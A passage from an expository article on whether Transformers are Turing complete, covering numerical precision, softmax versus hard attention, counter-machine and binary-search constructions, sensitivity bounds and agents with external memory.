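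Their proof uses work by Dale Schuurmans and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a similar system is Turing complete if it can add up to two symbols per step, which lets the queue grow without limit. In 2023 Schuurmans had claimed that a language model that reads and writes an external memory is Turing complete. He supported this with tests in which a real model carried out every basic operation of a Turing-complete language. Cui and colleagues note that he did not prove how a Transformer could implement these operations.

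These results depend on keeping the manager simple. A manager that can run Python programs makes the whole system Turing complete, regardless of the model it contains. Cui and colleagues therefore allow the manager only basic operations, such as moving the window or adding a symbol to the queue.

### A tape or a larger machine

A growing context can store unlimited information, like a Turing machine's tape, while the Transformer's weights stay fixed, like the machine's rule table. Programming languages are called Turing complete even though real computers have limited memory. Strobl and colleagues point out that with a fixed maximum length every language is finite, so many of the differences that the theory studies disappear. The Turing-complete systems that Cui and colleagues describe also need a part that can grow, either a queue or external memory.

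The context in the theorem stores information as a tape does, but attention reads it differently. A Turing machine looks at one cell per step, so the work per step stays constant. The decoder compares its current position with every earlier one, so each step takes more work than the last, and the values it compares need more and more bits. In this respect, a longer context does require a larger machine.

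The decoder also never erases anything. A Turing machine can spend a million steps on the same ten cells of tape, but the decoder simulating it accumulates a million symbols. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) avoids this with a context window that grows only in proportion to the tape the machine uses, but its Transformer needs more than one generated step for each step of the machine.

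## Numerical precision and softmax attention

### A fixed number of bits

Pérez and colleagues note that their theorem fails if every number in the Transformer has a fixed number of bits. The positional values n, 1/n and 1/n² can then take only finitely many combinations, so an unlimited number of positions must share a finite set of labels. Attaching these labels to the symbols only enlarges the alphabet, and without further information about position, only the proportions of the symbols matter.

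Suppose there are m labels. Then two of the first m + 1 positions, i < j, must share a label. Consider the string of length m + 1 that has an a at every position up to i and a b at every later one, and a second string made by swapping the symbols at i and j. The encoder produces the same keys and values for both strings, but in a different order. Attention does not depend on that order, so the decoder gives the same answer for both. Yet the first string has the form a…ab…b and the second has a b before an a, a difference that a finite automaton with a few states can detect. The failure may appear only in very long strings. With 16 bits for each of the three positional values, there can be up to 2⁴⁸ labels, about 280 trillion.

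This argument requires an unmasked encoder, in which every position attends to the whole input. In a decoder, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which provides some information about order even without labels. For example, a position that holds an a can check whether any b came before it. The argument therefore does not apply to today's decoder-only language models.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved a limit for masked decoders with softmax attention and rotary positional encoding, a common method that expresses the distance between two positions through angles. If all numbers have q decimal places, the angles repeat after a certain distance. Softmax also divides by a total with one term per position, and any positive term is at least 10^(−q). More than 10^(2q) such terms bring the total above 10^q,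 the largest number the network can represent. The total then counts as infinite, and every attention weight becomes zero. From some length on, the decoder therefore writes exactly the same text for certain sums of the form 1+1+…+1 that have different answers.

With three decimal places, a million positions are enough to cause this overflow. On real hardware, however, standard 32-bit floating-point numbers go up to about 3 × 10³⁸, and no term of the sum exceeds 1, so the sum would not overflow at any practical length.

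Some types of Transformer can be Turing complete even with fixed precision. In 2025 Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a Transformer with a constant number of bits can simulate a Turing machine. According to *SoftMax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, their construction uses hard attention, so the overflow argument does not apply to it.

### Precision that grows with the computation

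The original theorem needs only about log T bits per value to simulate T steps of a Turing machine (Corollary 12 of the 2021 paper), far fewer than "arbitrary precision" suggests. This is enough because in T steps the machine's head cannot move beyond cell T and the decoder writes at most T vectors. Even a machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps on an input of n symbols needs only about n bits per value. Attention scores are computed by multiplying several numbers of this size, so they take a few times as many bits, but the number of bits still grows logarithmically with T.

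By contrast, the 2020 proof by Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal relies on Siegelmann and Sontag's construction and needs on the order of 2ⁿ digits of precision to simulate a Turing machine that fills 2ⁿ tape cells.

Corollary 12 counts the bits of exact fractions, whereas ordinary hardware rounds. In the lookup described earlier, the latest visit to a cell scores only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ higher than the previous one at step 1,000. If the head is then near cell 500, this gap is what remains after two products of about 0.0005 cancel. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.0005 are about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ apart, more than 40,000 times the gap. The network would still find the right cell, because wrong cells score much lower, but it could copy an outdated symbol from it. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) likewise argue in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*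 that rounding, even with 32 bits, can break earlier logarithmic-precision constructions at short context lengths.

### Why softmax is harder

Softmax turns a difference of g between two scores into a ratio of e^g between their weights. If g is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, the two visits get almost equal weight, so the decoder retrieves a nearly even mixture of an old symbol and the current one.

Multiplying all scores by a large factor concentrates attention on the highest score. At step 1,000, the factor has to be about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ to give the latest visit 99% of the weight that the two visits share. It has to keep growing as the computation continues, so no fixed set of parameters is enough. Pérez and colleagues called the analysis of softmax a challenging problem and suggested studying it with limited precision, following a 2018 paper by Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav. That paper had shown that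 types of recurrent networks differ in computational power when precision is limited.

Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, calculated how large the factor must be. If the best score exceeds the next by 1/n^k for inputs of length n, a factor on the order of n^k·log n lets softmax approximate average-hard attention with the same weights. The gap in the original lookup shrinks like 1/n⁵, so the factor would be around n⁵·log n. The bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

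Softmax can imitate unique-hard attention more easily than average-hard attention. With suitable positional encodings, a factor of n is enough, because the intermediate results can all be true-or-false values. If softmax returns 0.9 where hard attention would return 1, a feed-forward network can round the result before the error spreads. Average-hard attention produces fractions of many sizes, so there is no finite set of correct values to round to.

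Some such device is necessary because, as Hahn showed, a single symbol loses influence as the input grows. If one part of a network outputs values for "yes" and "no" that differ by only 1/n, a next part that requires a fixed difference cannot use them. Yang and colleagues identify four ways around this: scaling the attention scores with the input length, rounding, layer normalisation in its original form, and positional values that grow without limit.

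### Turing completeness through counting

In November 2025 Hongjian Jiang, Michael Hahn, Georg Zetzsche and Anthony Lin proved that softmax Transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete. They avoided the delicate lookup by simulating a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines are Turing-complete.

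The decoder records which transition the machine makes at each step. A counter's value depends only on how often each transition has occurred. Softmax attention suits this task because equal scores give the exact proportion of each symbol, and it doesn't have to pick out a position whose score is only slightly higher than the others. For example, to check whether a string has an even number of a's, the machine starts a counter at the number of a's and repeatedly subtracts 2. With four a's, the decoder writes the symbol for "subtract" twice and then accepts. With three, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the decoder stops without accepting.

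Counting captures too little about order, and Jiang and colleagues prove that this version cannot recognise palindromes. They therefore add a relative positional encoding, the same for every machine, which raises the attention score for certain pairs of positions. The binary digits of the later position determine which earlier positions get the higher score. The decoder pads the input with dummy symbols until the digits of the current length show where each letter occurs. For the input bba, it first pads to length 17 (10001 in binary), whose last three digits mark the a in third place. It then pads to length 22 (10110), whose last three digits mark the two b's. These two lengths become the starting values of the counters.

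This method is extremely slow. An input of 20 symbols needs more than two million symbols of padding. Brösamle and Eckstein report that the total number of generated steps is exponential in the running time of the Turing machine. The counts become so large that the number of bits per value has to grow in proportion to the running time, whereas in the 2021 theorem it only has to grow with the logarithm of the running time.

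Jiang and colleagues also prove that an idealised learning procedure would find a solution that works at all lengths if it sees all inputs up to some sufficient length. They trained Llama-style Transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 100 symbols, using five tasks that included recognising prime numbers and checking products. When numbers were written as rows of identical letters, accuracy was at least 99.7% on inputs of up to 300 symbols. With binary numbers, accuracy was 100% with the relative encoding. Without it, accuracy was between 64% and 95% at the training lengths and below 1% on longer inputs. The results support the predicted role of the encoding, though the models were trained in the ordinary way and not by the idealised procedure in the proof.

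### Softmax with 16-bit numbers

Brösamle and Eckstein keep the number of steps low and let the network grow. They write each position in binary and give each digit its own component of the vector, so all internal values are −1, 0 or 1. The gaps between scores then shrink so slowly that the weights need to grow by less than the logarithm of the running time. After each attention step, a small network rounds any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, which prevents errors from building up.

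The decoder finds the latest visit to a cell by binary search, which takes one layer per digit. It also regularly writes out the head's position in binary, and uses successive layers to add the moves made since then. The table compares the growth rates of several constructions, ignoring constant factors. Here t is the Turing machine's running time and s is the number of tape cells it uses.

| Construction | Attention | Layers | Width | Bits per value | Generated steps |
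|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Average-hard | Fixed | Fixed | log t | t |
| Zhiyuan Li and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | log t | Fixed | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Fixed | t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log t | log t | log log t | t |
| The same, with summaries | Softmax | log s | log s | log log s | t |

The total number of parameters in the construction by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues grows slightly faster than t. In the construction by Brösamle and Eckstein, it grows only as the cube of log t. They estimate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ symbols. But a network built for a given maximum running time may fail beyond it, so their construction is a family of increasingly large networks rather than a single network.

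The last row of the table describes summarised chain of thought, in which the model regularly replaces its context with a summary of the machine's state, tape and head positions. The context then stays proportional to the length of the tape, however long the computation takes. The model has to summarise often enough to keep the context from growing, but not so often that the summaries lengthen the whole text.

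Brösamle and Eckstein also tested whether more layers or more bits of precision help a trained model. They taught Transformers to imitate a depth-first search on very hard Sudokus, either in one long chain or in segments of 512 symbols linked by summaries. With summaries, six layers were enough. Without them, a six-layer model trained on chains of up to 16,384 symbols performed poorly long before reaching that length. Using eight layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference.

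A larger, 12-layer model with summaries was trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 symbols to solve. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each take between one and nine million symbols. The comparison of layers and bits fits the theory, but it covers only one task. Extra layers also give a model more parameters, and longer training alone partly fixed the six-layer model's failure.

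### Limits that remain with exact arithmetic

Qiao and colleagues extend Hahn's argument about softmax to decoders that write intermediate steps. Like him, they assume bounded attention scores and layers whose output changes at most proportionally to a change in their input. Changing any one symbol except the last then changes the decoder's output by at most C·(ln n)^(L−1)/n, where n is the length of the sequence, L the number of layers and C a constant that depends on the network. The logarithmic factor arises because early positions can attend to only a few symbols, so a change near the start affects them strongly, and later layers pass the effect on. Qiao and colleagues give an example that matches the bound up to a constant factor.

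Generating intermediate steps does not help under these assumptions. Suppose two long inputs differ in one symbol and need different answers. At some point, the decoder has to write a different symbol for each. Until then its output is the same for both, so the two sequences still differ in only one place and are longer than before. The decoder's scores for the next symbol are therefore almost identical for both, so on long inputs the highest-scoring symbol cannot differ if it must always beat the others by a fixed margin.

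A decoder that takes the top-scoring symbol needs no such margin. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of finding a network that does arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length. Their proof assumes that training produces a continuous distribution over the weights and that the number of permitted chains of steps per input grows more slowly than roughly √n. The result does not rule out a trained network that is correct up to some maximum length. Whether their decoder is Turing-complete without these assumptions is still open.

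The result of Jiang and colleagues is compatible with this bound because their Transformer breaks both of the bound's assumptions. They multiply the attention scores by log n, so an advantage of s in the original score multiplies a position's weight by n^s. If s is greater than 1, one position can outweigh all the others together. Their feed-forward networks also contain units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Counts of 500 and 501 among 1,000 symbols differ by only 0.001 as proportions, but such a unit can output 0 for one and 1 for the other. A steep ordinary unit could do the same at any given length, but it would have to become steeper as the length grows.

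The sensitivity bound does not affect the 2021 theorem either, which uses hard attention and a positional value that grows without limit. Qiao and colleagues, following Cui and colleagues, describe that theorem as limited to inputs of bounded length, with a different Transformer for each bound. This is a mistake, because the weights for a given Turing machine are the same for inputs of every length. Qiao and colleagues make the same mistake about the result by Jiang and colleagues, whose Transformer also handles inputs of any length. The description does fit the networks of Brösamle and Eckstein.

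To get around the limits they found, Qiao and colleagues move the memory out of the Transformer. Their agent consists of two Transformers with fixed precision, an external memory and a few simple tools. In each cycle, one Transformer decides whether to stop and the other applies the transition function of the Turing machine, while the tools pass text between them and update the memory. Qiao and colleagues prove that such agents are Turing-complete. The tools are the same for every Turing machine and the precision depends only on the machine's number of states, but the memory has to grow with the input and the running time.

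They also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations. The agents' tools did no arithmetic. Using an agent raised the accuracy of the language model GLM4.5-air from 73% to 83% overall, and by 35 percentage points on the longest expressions. Agents sometimes did worse on short expressions, because each extra call can introduce a mistake. Thirty operations are far too few to test a theorem about unlimited length, so the gain more likely comes from splitting the calculation into small steps.
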